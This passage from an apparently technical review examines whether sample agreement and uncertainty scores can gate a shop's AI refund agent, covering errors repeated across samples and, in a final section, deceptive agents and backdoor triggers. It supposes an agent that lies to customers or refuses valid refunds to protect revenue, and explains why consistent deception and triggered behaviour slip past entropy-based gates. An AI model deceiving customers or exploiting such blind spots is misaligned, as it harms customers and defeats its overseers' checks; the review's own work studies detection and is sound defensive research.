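Uniform samples don't fully explain the poor ranking on TruthfulQA either. When entailment models grouped the samples, most questions had several groups, yet semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.51, so the samples varied no more on wrong answers than on right ones. A small language model marked the answers, and its marks matched those based on reference answers only 77% of the time. Marking errors may also have pulled the AUROC towards 0.5.

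### When uniform samples hurt a gate

Liu advises against trusting sampling methods when more than 5% of questions give a single group. That rule is too strict for a good agent, which should agree with itself on most easy refunds. What matters is whether it agrees with itself less often when it is wrong. If a gate records only whether all samples agree, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}}{2},$$

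where $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of right and wrong actions on which the samples are unanimous. If these are 95% and 60%, the AUROC is 0.675. If post-training raises them to 99% and 95%, it falls to 0.52. The agent may make no more mistakes than before, but the gate can now see one in twenty of them instead of two in five.

Token entropy did better on mathematics. On 500 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-14B was right 84.4% of the time, and the maximum token entropy detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.724. Keeping only the lowest-entropy half of the answers raised accuracy to 93.2%. But response length was a better signal, with an AUROC of 0.849 and an accuracy of 96.0% when half the answers were kept. Adding entropy to length improved the AUROC by 0.002. On TruthfulQA, length detected errors at close to chance, so a developer can't assume that either score will work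 for a new kind of action.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Many recent models learn from tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics with known answers or code with tests. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, this way on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The paper defines confidence as the product of the token probabilities, but a product over a long solution could hardly average 0.88, so the figures are probably per-token averages.

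Some measures improved as confidence rose. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the calibration error of the token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.263. Ma and colleagues point out that calibration error can fall simply because accuracy has risen closer to an already high confidence. Their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Both values exceed the corresponding calibration error, which the printed formula for overconfidence doesn't allow, so they must have calculated it differently, and the size of the increase is hard to interpret.

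The ranking changed little. The AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.749 on the mathematics benchmarks but rose from 0.698 to 0.767 on three sets of programming tasks. A developer who gates on this confidence may therefore need only a new cut-off.

Ma and colleagues did not measure agreement between samples, which can change differently from token probabilities. Liu cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raised the entropy of individual tokens but lowered the entropy of final answers. A model trained this way may reason in more varied ways but reach fewer different answers. An agent's token entropy could be high throughout its reasoning even when every sample ends with the same refund.

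### Rewarding agreement itself

A developer who has no verified answers to train on can reward a model for matching the majority of its own samples or for low entropy. Training then optimises the same quantity that the gate uses to look for errors.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 cases. In 80 of them, its most common proposal is right and appears in 80% of runs. In the other 20, its most common proposal is wrong and appears in 60% of runs, while the right one appears in 40%. A single run is right in 72% of cases on average, and with enough samples the agreement score separates the two groups perfectly.

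Now the developer rewards every proposal that matches the majority. The majority's shares of 80% and 60% both move towards 100%. After training, a single run is right in 80% of cases, which looks like an improvement of eight points. But the 20 errors that used to vary between runs now repeat in every run, so the agreement score is 1 in every case and its AUROC has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

Token entropy doesn't help either, because a model that always proposes the same refund gives it a probability close to 1. Recalibration can only give all 100 cases the same confidence, 0.8. A shop that buys access to a model may not know whether the provider used such a reward, so it has to look for the effect in its own checked cases.

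### Repairs and what they cost

The easiest repair is to rescale the scores afterwards. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of Liu's token entropies on TruthfulQA from 0.182 to 0.021, but like other rescaling, it can't be expected to improve the ranking. More elaborate processing can even lose information. Ma and colleagues trained a small classifier on token statistics to predict whether an answer was right. Its average AUROC was 0.575, well below the 0.749 of the token probabilities themselves.

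Another approach is to reward calibration during training. Rewarding calibration conflicts with improving accuracy when a model is overconfident. The model tends to be more confident in right answers than wrong ones, so making right answers more likely raises its average confidence, but calibration requires lowering it. Ma and colleagues compared two existing methods, CCGSPG and RLCR, with training on correctness alone. CCGSPG adjusts the training signal according to the model's token confidence. RLCR has the model state its confidence and adds the Brier score of that confidence as a penalty.

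| Training | Confidence from | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.749 |
| CCGSPG | token probabilities | 57.6% | 0.231 | 0.815 |
| Correctness alone | stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |
| RLCR | stated confidence | 56.5% | 0.137 | 0.754 |

These are averages over the five mathematics benchmarks. CCGSPG improved the ranking of token probabilities but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. RLCR's accuracy is well below the first row's, partly because the model was asked to state its confidence at all. Compared with the same model given the same kind of prompt, RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average, but by 7.2 points on one set of competition problems.

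Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, avoids most of the conflict by rewarding the solution and the stated confidence separately. It rewards the solution tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens for matching a mixture of whether this solution was right and the share of the model's eight attempts at the problem that were right. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. However, it improves the confidence that the model writes after its solution, and the tests don't show whether token entropy or agreement improved as well.

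A third group of methods is meant to preserve diversity. Liu describes versions of preference training that reward entropy or learn from rare but good responses, and a prompting method that reportedly recovers about two-thirds of a base model's diversity. Liu did not test whether any of them improves error detection. More diverse samples help a gate only if the extra disagreement falls mainly on wrong actions. If disagreement rose just as much for correct refunds as for wrong ones, the gate would send more cases to staff without catching a larger share of the agent's mistakes.

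### Calibration or ranking

| Cause | Calibration | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | lost on mathematics, often through underconfidence | not measured by Nakkiran and colleagues |
| Preference training | usually lost, and easier to restore for token probabilities than for sample counts | partly kept by token entropy, lost by sampling where all samples agree |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | more overconfidence, though total error can fall | slightly worse on mathematics, better on code |
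| Rewards for agreement or low entropy | lost | lost as all cases approach the same score |

None of these experiments involved an agent with tools. But the agents in Mehta's study ran on post-trained models, and agreement between their runs still detected wrong answers moderately well. So post-training doesn't always destroy a signal's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, even where it has probably damaged calibration.

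A shop can measure how much calibration and ranking have worsened by checking a random sample of refunds after each change of model. Calibration is easier to check because every refund in the sample contributes to the estimate. Ranking depends on how the wrong refunds score, and an accurate agent makes few of them. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the shop has to check about 3,000 to find 30 errors and see in how many of them the agent's sampled answers all agreed.

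## Errors that every sample repeats

Suppose the shop's agent makes 200 wrong proposals over several months, and for 40% of them every sample repeats the same error. A gate that passes unanimous actions will let those 80 through, so it can stop at most 120. Changing the threshold won't help, because no level of agreement is higher than unanimity, and the only stricter gate would send every action to staff.

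Taking more samples measures agreement more precisely, which helps with errors that only look repeated. If the agent proposes an alternative 3% of the time, ten samples will usually miss it, but a hundred samples will miss it only 5% of the time. The agent makes the 80 wrong proposals here every time, so a thousand samples would agree on them too.

Repeated errors also limit the AUROC. At best, every varying error ranks above every correct action. A repeated error ties with the correct actions on which all samples agree and ranks below the others. If $s$ is the share of errors that repeat and $u$ is the share of correct actions on which all samples agree, then

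$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - s\left(1 - \frac{u}{2}\right).$$

With $s = 0.4$ and $u = 0.9$, the limit is 0.78. For repeated errors alone, $s = 1$ and the limit is $u/2$, which is never better than guessing. Tan and colleagues found a similar result in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied across samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that all 15 samples repeated. Token probabilities did little better on the repeated errors, at 0.46 to 0.63.

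### Why samples agree on a mistake

Samples can differ only in what the model generates after sampling starts. They share the model, the instructions and everything the agent has read or written so far, any of which can introduce a mistake.

| Cause | Example | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Learned misconception | The agent counts every return window from delivery | The model, or the rule in its instructions |
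| Misreading of the request | The agent takes "the second pair" to mean the pair listed second in the order | The wording or order of the input |
| False or planted tool result | The database holds an old price, or a customer has hidden an instruction in a product review | The source of the information |
| The agent's own earlier mistake | The case record names the wrong pair | The starting point, which must come before the note |

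A model can misread a request even when it has the right knowledge. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) compare this to how people answer a trick question from psychology. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. A model may likewise respond to a similar request instead of the one it was given, and do so in every sample.

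### How many errors repeat

Among Mehta's agents, repeated errors ranged from 25% of wrong majority answers for Llama to 61% for Claude. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a larger test on single questions. In a graduate course, 53 people wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from three versions of GPT-4.1, for 265,000 samples in total. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

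| Model | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Share of all wrong answers that a cut-off of 0.8 would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, answering directly | 59% | 39% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 59% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1, answering directly | 77% | 48% | 71% |

GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than the smaller model's but no more accurate. On 28% of the questions, everyone who tested GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with at least 80% agreement among the model's samples, even though the prompts differed. This evidence is limited because only two or three people tested each question on average, and a few of the reference answers may be wrong.

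These models date from 2025, but Ding found a similar pattern in a small check of newer ones. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at that level of agreement was 20%.

Larger models don't necessarily make fewer repeated errors. Tan and colleagues counted repeated errors and errors that varied between samples in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, varying errors became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. A shop that upgrades its agent may therefore see fewer errors overall, but its gate may catch a smaller share of them.

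### Certain errors, even with the right knowledge

A model can be certain of a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then added a short preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the questions that the model now got wrong. For each of three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still classified as certain.

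Instruction tuning made the problem worse. About 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Some high-certainty errors also recurred when the preamble changed. Of the errors that a Llama model made with high certainty under at least one of two preambles, 27% were high-certainty under both. The overlap for random selections of its errors was less than 4%.

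A follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), found that 9% to 43% of errors on questions whose answers the model knew came with high certainty. Some methods for reducing errors worked well on average but failed disproportionately on these cases. Both studies used small open models and chose preambles that caused errors, so the percentages don't estimate how often an agent would be confidently wrong in practice.

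Common misconceptions are even harder to detect with uncertainty signals. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy with Qwen2-7B, close to Liu's 0.548 for another Qwen model. Classifiers that read the internal states of four models reached 0.80 to 0.94. However, those classifiers judged right and wrong answers supplied by the dataset, not answers the models had written. On ordinary questions, their advantage over other signals largely disappeared.

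A model's own earlier mistakes can have a similar effect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had four Qwen3 models write long factual answers and checked each claim on the web. Unsupported claims often came in runs of consecutive claims. For each model, later claims in a run had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy on average than first claims, and there were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones. A gate would therefore be most likely to catch the first mistake, before the agent builds on it. The published comparison covers only unsupported claims, so entropy may also have fallen for correct claims later in the text.

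### Errors as bias and variance

If most errors on difficult work vary between samples, repeated errors matter less. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting a model's error into a consistent part, the bias, and an inconsistent part, the variance. They call the share due to variance error-incoherence. Over a set of questions $q$,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_q \text{variance}(q)}{\sum_q \text{error}(q)}.$$

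Their main version measures these quantities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but squared error gave similar results and is easier to work through. Suppose the right refund is €60 and the agent proposes €140 with probability $w$. If we count a right proposal as $(1, 0)$ and a wrong one as $(0, 1)$, the average squared error is $2w$. The average proposal is $(1-w, w)$, so the squared bias is $2w^2$ and the variance is $2w(1-w)$. Error-incoherence is therefore $1-w$, which means that variance makes up 70% of the error when the agent is wrong in 30% of samples and none of it when the agent is wrong in every sample.

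Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included GPQA, a broad set of exam questions and software repairs. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers split the attempts at each task by length, variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer ones, although both groups were about equally accurate.

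As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of variance stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. This difference may explain why Tan and colleagues, who used fairly easy trivia and science questions, found that repeated errors persisted in larger models. It also fits Ding's results on competition mathematics, where GPT-4.1's average agreement was only 46% and confident errors often had no single wrong answer in common.

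A gate should therefore detect a larger share of the errors in a complicated return than in a routine one. A capable agent makes few errors in routine cases, and those tend to repeat in every sample. But higher variance on hard cases can also cause more false stops, because the samples may disagree even when the proposal is right.

A gate may also have less variation to measure than the study suggests. For the multiple-choice questions, each sample came with different worked examples in the prompt, while a gate normally resamples from an identical transcript. For the software repairs, Hägele and colleagues compared complete runs, but by the time an agent proposes an action, some of that variation may already be fixed in its history. All the models are from 2025, so the balance may have shifted in current ones.

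In one experiment with 320 o4-mini answers to each GPQA question, averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias unchanged. Averaging more answers therefore reduces only the part of the error that varies between samples.

### Telling unanimous answers apart

When all samples agree, a developer can look for differences in how the model produced them. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. The conversion discards their overall level. Logits of 20 and 15 give the same probabilities as logits of 8 and 3, with 0.993 for the first token. Semantic Energy keeps the level by averaging the negative logits of the tokens in a group of $n$ answers that mean the same:

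$$U = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of the token at position $t$. A lower value means less uncertainty. The hope is that logits are higher where the model has had more training.

Ma and colleagues tested Semantic Energy on questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning. In some datasets, nearly half of those answers were wrong. Semantic entropy gives all these questions the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Semantic Energy reached 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two datasets, which is better but would still make a weak gate. It also lacks a firm basis in how models learn, because it depends on the overall level of the logits, while the standard training loss depends only on the probabilities and doesn't change if all the logits rise by the same amount. Providers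 that withhold token probabilities are also unlikely to release the logits that Semantic Energy needs.

Gradient sensitivity relies on a different idea, that a fact learned from many contexts is more stable than a memorised mistake. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, take the model's answer and pick out the named entity in it, such as a person or place. They compute the gradient $g$, which shows how small changes to the model's last block would affect the probability of that entity. Then they add random noise to the numerical representation of the question and compute the gradient again, as $g'$. The score is

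$$S = \lVert g\rVert\,\bigl(1 - \cos(g, g')\bigr),$$

which is high when the gradient is large and the noise changes its direction.

On questions where five samples largely agreed, this score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78 for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The advantage depended on the dataset. With Llama 3 on real search questions, gradient sensitivity reached 0.766, barely above the 0.761 for the count-based version of semantic entropy. The method needs full access to the model and extra computation to calculate gradients. Liew and colleagues warn that it may flag rare but true facts, since a model may have memorised those too. They designed it for answers that contain a named entity, so it would need changes to judge a refund amount.

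### Changing the input

Rewording the request can expose an error that depends on the original wording. A developer could paraphrase the customer's message ten ways, sample an action for each version, and compare the actions as before. The preamble experiments suggest this would sometimes work, because the models could answer correctly and failed only in a particular context.

Kim and colleagues tested paraphrases on factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They use "confabulation" for errors that recur under every rewording, while Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that change from sample to sample. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

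When a model got a question wrong, Kim and colleagues paraphrased it, changed the instructions and varied the sampling settings. The table shows the results with about ten paraphrases. Adding more changed the classification little.

| Instructions | Some variant gave the right answer | Every variant gave a wrong answer | Never right, but some variant expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
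| One version allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The first column probably overstates what rewording can do for a gate. The variants included new sampling settings, so some of the 62% would have changed on ordinary resampling. The right answer was also uncommon even where at least one of 30 paraphrases produced it, typically appearing for only 13% to 17% of them. At 15%, ten paraphrases would include a right answer about 80% of the time ($1 - 0.85^{10}$), but a majority vote would still usually choose a wrong one. A gate only has to detect that the answers disagree, so it could benefit even when voting fails.

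Allowing the model to admit uncertainty may be the easier change. At least one variant then showed some doubt for most of the persistent errors. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining errors.

Changing the order of the input can also reveal unstable agreement. Ding shuffled the answer options for 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content across all orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Some of the apparent confidence had come from an option's position. The shop could similarly rearrange the list of items the customer bought and check whether the agent still refunds the same pair.

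Both methods can create false alarms. In the same experiment, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, so some right answers also depended on the original order. Neither method helps when the error has another cause. For example, an agent that always counts the return window from delivery will probably do so however the customer words the complaint.

### Asking a second model

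A second model may not make the same errors as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made repeated errors. They also trained a classifier on the internal state of a second model as it processed the first model's answer. Adding Llama 3.1 70B as the second model raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors on science questions from 0.83 to 0.88.

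Other studies found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models and reported that when both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions they both missed, though they have no publicly stated connection. In Ding's check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice the rate expected by chance.

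The format of the questions may explain part of the difference. A multiple-choice question has fewer possible wrong answers than an open one, so two models that both miss it are more likely to give the same answer. Tan and colleagues also counted an overlap only if the second model repeated the error consistently. A choice between two refund amounts is closer to multiple choice, so 9.6% may be too optimistic an estimate for the shop.

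*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that the formula Lin and colleagues use for two steps of a run also gives the rate at which two models accept the same false claim. That rate depends on how often each model accepts false claims and on the correlation between their errors. If both models accept 20% of false claims, they share an error on 9.8% of false claims when the correlation is 0.36 and on 8.2% when it is 0.26. If the second model accepts only 10% of false claims and the correlation is still 0.26, the rate falls to 5.1%. Making the second model more accurate can therefore reduce shared errors more than lowering the correlation does.

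Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families, instead of the same family, did little to reduce shared errors. They tested 15 open models on fixed true and false claims, using classifiers that read the models' internal states. For one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When the researchers used the models' written verdicts instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Errors may overlap even more when one model checks another's work instead of judging fixed claims.

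Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labelled cases. Each model judges a claim and its opposite, such as "the shoes came back within the return window" and "the shoes came back after it". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But a model that always counts the return window from delivery can accept the false claim and reject the true one without contradicting itself, so the test gives only a minimum number of shared errors and can't show that a consistent answer is right.

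Using more models doesn't remove the problem entirely. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers, including voting, could exceed 94.8% accuracy. Based on the models' pairwise correlations, the expected rate of joint failure was only about 2%, so a developer can't infer this risk from pairs alone. In further tests, every model failed on the same 7.9% of programming tasks and the same 12.7% of GPQA questions asked without answer options.

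These figures are upper limits on the errors that would pass a gate requiring all the models to agree, because models that are all wrong may still give different answers, and the gate would then stop the action. Such a gate would also stop many correct actions, and each check would require dozens of model calls.

A second model offers little protection against a false tool result. If both models read an outdated price of €140 in the shop's database, they will probably propose the same refund. To catch that error, the shop has to compare the price with a record from outside that database, such as the customer's payment.

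## Models that deceive

In the previous section, the agent made mistakes because it relied on a wrong rule, a misreading or an outdated price. An agent may also take a wrong action when it has what it needs to take the right one. Suppose a customer returns damaged shoes 20 days after buying them, within the shop's 30-day window, but the agent closes the case without a refund. Perhaps it miscounted the days, or counted correctly but told the customer that the window had closed. Or perhaps its training rewarded revenue, and it now turns down valid refunds to keep revenue high.

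### Mistakes, lies and hidden aims

Miscounting is an ordinary error rather than a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Turning down refunds to protect revenue is closer to strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. A model may lie without having a hidden aim, only because a user asked it to play a swindler in a story, and an agent with a hidden aim may never need to lie if it can leave a refund unpaid.

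Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals to separate simple deception from strategic deception. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. Researchers tell the two apart by changing what the audience knows and checking whether the behaviour changes too. The shop could check whether its agent still turns down valid refunds when the agent expects staff to review every case. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) likewise describes strategic deception as goal-directed and often sensitive to incentives or signs of an evaluation.

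A gate resamples the agent in a single situation, with the transcript held fixed. A hidden aim is a pattern across situations, so even a perfect measure of disagreement within one situation can miss it. *AI Deception* (2025) makes consistency part of its definition, counting a false statement as deception only if it reliably misleads and benefits the model. Deception in that sense is more likely to be a repeated error than a varying one.

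### What resampling can reveal

Entropy measures how predictable the agent's next words or actions are, but doesn't compare them with what the model believes or what the agent is trying to achieve. If the agent tells this customer in every sample that the window has closed, entropy is close to zero whether the agent miscounted, lied or followed a hidden aim.

A model that lies more reliably can have lower entropy. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines a model's probability of lying as one minus the probability that it gives a true answer when it intends to lie. As the probability of lying rises from 0.5 to 1, the entropy of the choice between truth and falsehood falls to zero.

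The table assumes that the agent either pays the refund or wrongly refuses it, and that the gate draws ten samples.

| Share of samples that refuse | Entropy (bits) | Chance that all ten refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 | almost zero |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.0006% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 60% |
| 98% | 0.14 | 82% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Resampling is a strong check on misconduct that varies between samples of the same case. If the agent refuses in 30% of samples, a gate that requires unanimity will almost never let the refusal through. But resampling can't catch an agent that always refuses, however many samples are drawn. Entropy is also the same whether the agent refuses in 2% or 98% of samples, so staff can't tell from the score which of the two actions is dishonest.

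The result also depends on whether the gate compares messages or actions. An agent that lies to avoid giving a refund could give many different false explanations. In ten samples, it might tell the customer that the return window has closed, that the damage is normal wear, or that the shop never sold the shoes. Semantic entropy over the messages would be high, but every sample would end in a refusal, so a gate that compared only actions would let the refusal through.

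There appears to be no published test of semantic entropy or action agreement on deceptive agents. The closest evidence comes from studies of the entropy of models with hidden triggers, the token probabilities of deceptive answers, and lie detectors that use other signals.

### Behaviour tied to a cue

A backdoor is a learned rule that changes a model's behaviour only when its input contains a particular cue, called a trigger. An attacker can create one by tampering with the training data. Researchers create backdoors in the same way to build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a bad behaviour so that others can test detectors on them.

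According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a working backdoor takes effect on nearly all prompts that contain the trigger. That rate was measured across many different prompts rather than repeated samples of one, but it still limits how much repeated samples can disagree. If a trigger makes the shop's agent refuse a refund in 99% of responses across many messages, then ten responses to the same message will all be refusals at least 90% of the time on average ($0.99^{10}$), and more often if the exceptions cluster in a few messages.

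Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that triggers lower the entropy of a model's output. When the trigger called for one fixed sentence, the output became nearly deterministic. Entropy fell less when the trigger called for insecure code, because such code can be written in many ways. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) illustrates the drop in entropy with a request for a poem about joy. A model could normally write many different poems, but a trigger that demands a fixed reply leaves only one possible output.

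Bullwinkel and colleagues use this fall in entropy to scan models for backdoors. An uncertainty gate would let the action through because of the same low entropy. The scanner can treat it as suspicious because it tests each candidate phrase on a set of ordinary prompts to find phrases that make normally varied answers predictable. A gate has only the customer's message to work with, and low entropy there may just mean that the case is easy. The scanner also needs the model's files, so the shop could not run it on a model it reaches only through a provider's interface. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best on triggers with a fixed response.

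Rewording the customer's message might remove the trigger and expose the change in behaviour. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered or incomplete triggers often still worked, though how well depended on the model, so the agent could give the same wrong answer to several versions of the message.

Smith and colleagues question whether a backdoored model deceives strategically, since it may be following a conditioned reflex. This distinction matters for research on deception but less for the gate, which would miss a consistent refusal in either case.

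### Belief and commitment

A model that gives a false answer may still rate that answer as unlikely to be true. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by separating two ratings that a single confidence score can mix up. Belief is the model's rating of how likely its answer is to be factually correct. Commitment is its rating of how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. The two usually agree for an honest speaker, but a liar can strongly defend a claim without believing it.

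The main experiments used Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime supplied 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each, DeceptionBench supplied 300 scenarios with conflicting motives or outside pressure, and MASK supplied 334 items that test whether models contradict known facts or write disinformation. Some instructions asked for a false answer. After each answer, the model rated belief and commitment on separate ten-level scales.

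Another model, GPT-5 Nano, labelled the responses using the question, the reasoning, the answer and a reference for the honest response, but not the two ratings. It marked a response as deceptive if the response was an attempt to mislead someone or materially helped such an attempt. Giving a wrong answer or obeying a bad instruction did not count as deception by itself. The labels agreed well with human annotators' labels, with an F1 score of 0.916 for deceptive responses (1 would be perfect).

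In one scenario, Qwen was asked how a salesperson should describe a counterfeit luxury product so that customers believe it is authentic. Qwen advised stressing the product's resemblance to luxury goods without naming a brand. It rated its commitment at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05.

When the instructions were neutral, the labelling model marked 47% of Qwen's responses on DeceptionBench as deceptive, 57% of GLM's and 11% of GPT-OSS's. On ThoughtCrime, the models almost never deceived unless the instructions asked for a false answer. The table shows how well each score detected deception that the instructions had not requested.

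| Model and benchmark | Low belief | Low commitment | Low token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Stated belief had the highest AUROC in all four tests of Qwen and GLM. Token probability did better for GPT-OSS, but that result is based on about 30 deceptive responses. When Asad and colleagues pooled all the instructions, the AUROC of low belief rose as high as 0.99, partly because the score then also separated instructions that asked for falsehoods from those that didn't.

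The token scores were averaged over the whole response, including the reasoning and the two ratings, which may have diluted any uncertainty in the decision itself. Average token entropy did not change in a consistent direction either. On ThoughtCrime, instructions to answer falsely raised it by 0.16 to 0.23 nats in GPT-OSS and by 0.04 to 0.08 in GLM, but lowered it by 0.06 to 0.14 in Qwen. A cut-off that treats high entropy as a sign of lying would therefore be backwards for Qwen.

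The instructions or the role, rather than the answer itself, might have caused the low belief ratings. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed each model its answer again in a new conversation, without the original instructions. Qwen and GLM reported an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56 in the answers where they had deceived without being asked to, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 in the other answers. The ratings therefore don't depend entirely on the original context.

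It is less clear that the ratings measure belief. Advice on how to describe a counterfeit bag isn't true or false the way a date is, so a rating of "almost certainly incorrect" may partly express disapproval of the advice. The labelling model also read the reasoning that preceded the ratings. If that reasoning openly discussed misleading customers, the labels and the ratings could both reflect that discussion, and the method might do worse on a model whose reasoning is less open about deception.

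The deception rates don't show whether resampling would have helped, because Asad and colleagues drew only one response per scenario and instruction. Qwen's rate of 47% could mean that it always deceives in 47% of the scenarios, or that it deceives in 47% of samples in every scenario. A gate that required ten samples to agree would let through all of the deception in the first case and hardly any in the second, where all ten would deceive about once in 1,900 attempts. To tell which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to sample each scenario many times and label every response.

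Commitment was a weaker signal than belief, but it matters when a gate sends a case to a person. Asad and colleagues showed annotators two deceptive responses to the same prompt and asked which was more likely to influence them. Excluding ties, they chose the response with higher commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons. Staff who see only the agent's explanation may therefore find a well-defended lie more convincing, so they should also see the order and the policy.

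Recognising deception also doesn't stop a model from producing it. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on about 22,000 examples of unethical choices, then showed it pairs of its own responses to ThoughtCrime dilemmas. It predicted that it would give the deceptive response in 48% of cases, up from 9% before the training. When shown deceptive responses separately, it classified 95% of them as deceptive, up from 88%.

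### False answers with high stated belief

Asking about belief works less well if training has changed what the model reports as true. Asad and colleagues tested this with published backdoors that make models answer true-or-false questions wrongly when the message contains an ordinary trigger, such as an informal greeting. Six of the 12 combinations of model and trigger worked as intended and gave usable ratings.

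In five of the six, the false answers still had lower confidence than correct answers to prompts without the trigger. Low belief and low commitment reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85, and low token probability often did better, at 0.70 to 0.98. This seems to conflict with the fall in entropy that Bullwinkel and colleagues found. The difference may have arisen because their clearest case involved a fixed reply, whereas these models also had to write reasons and ratings around the false answer. Their training on one-word answers had not covered that.

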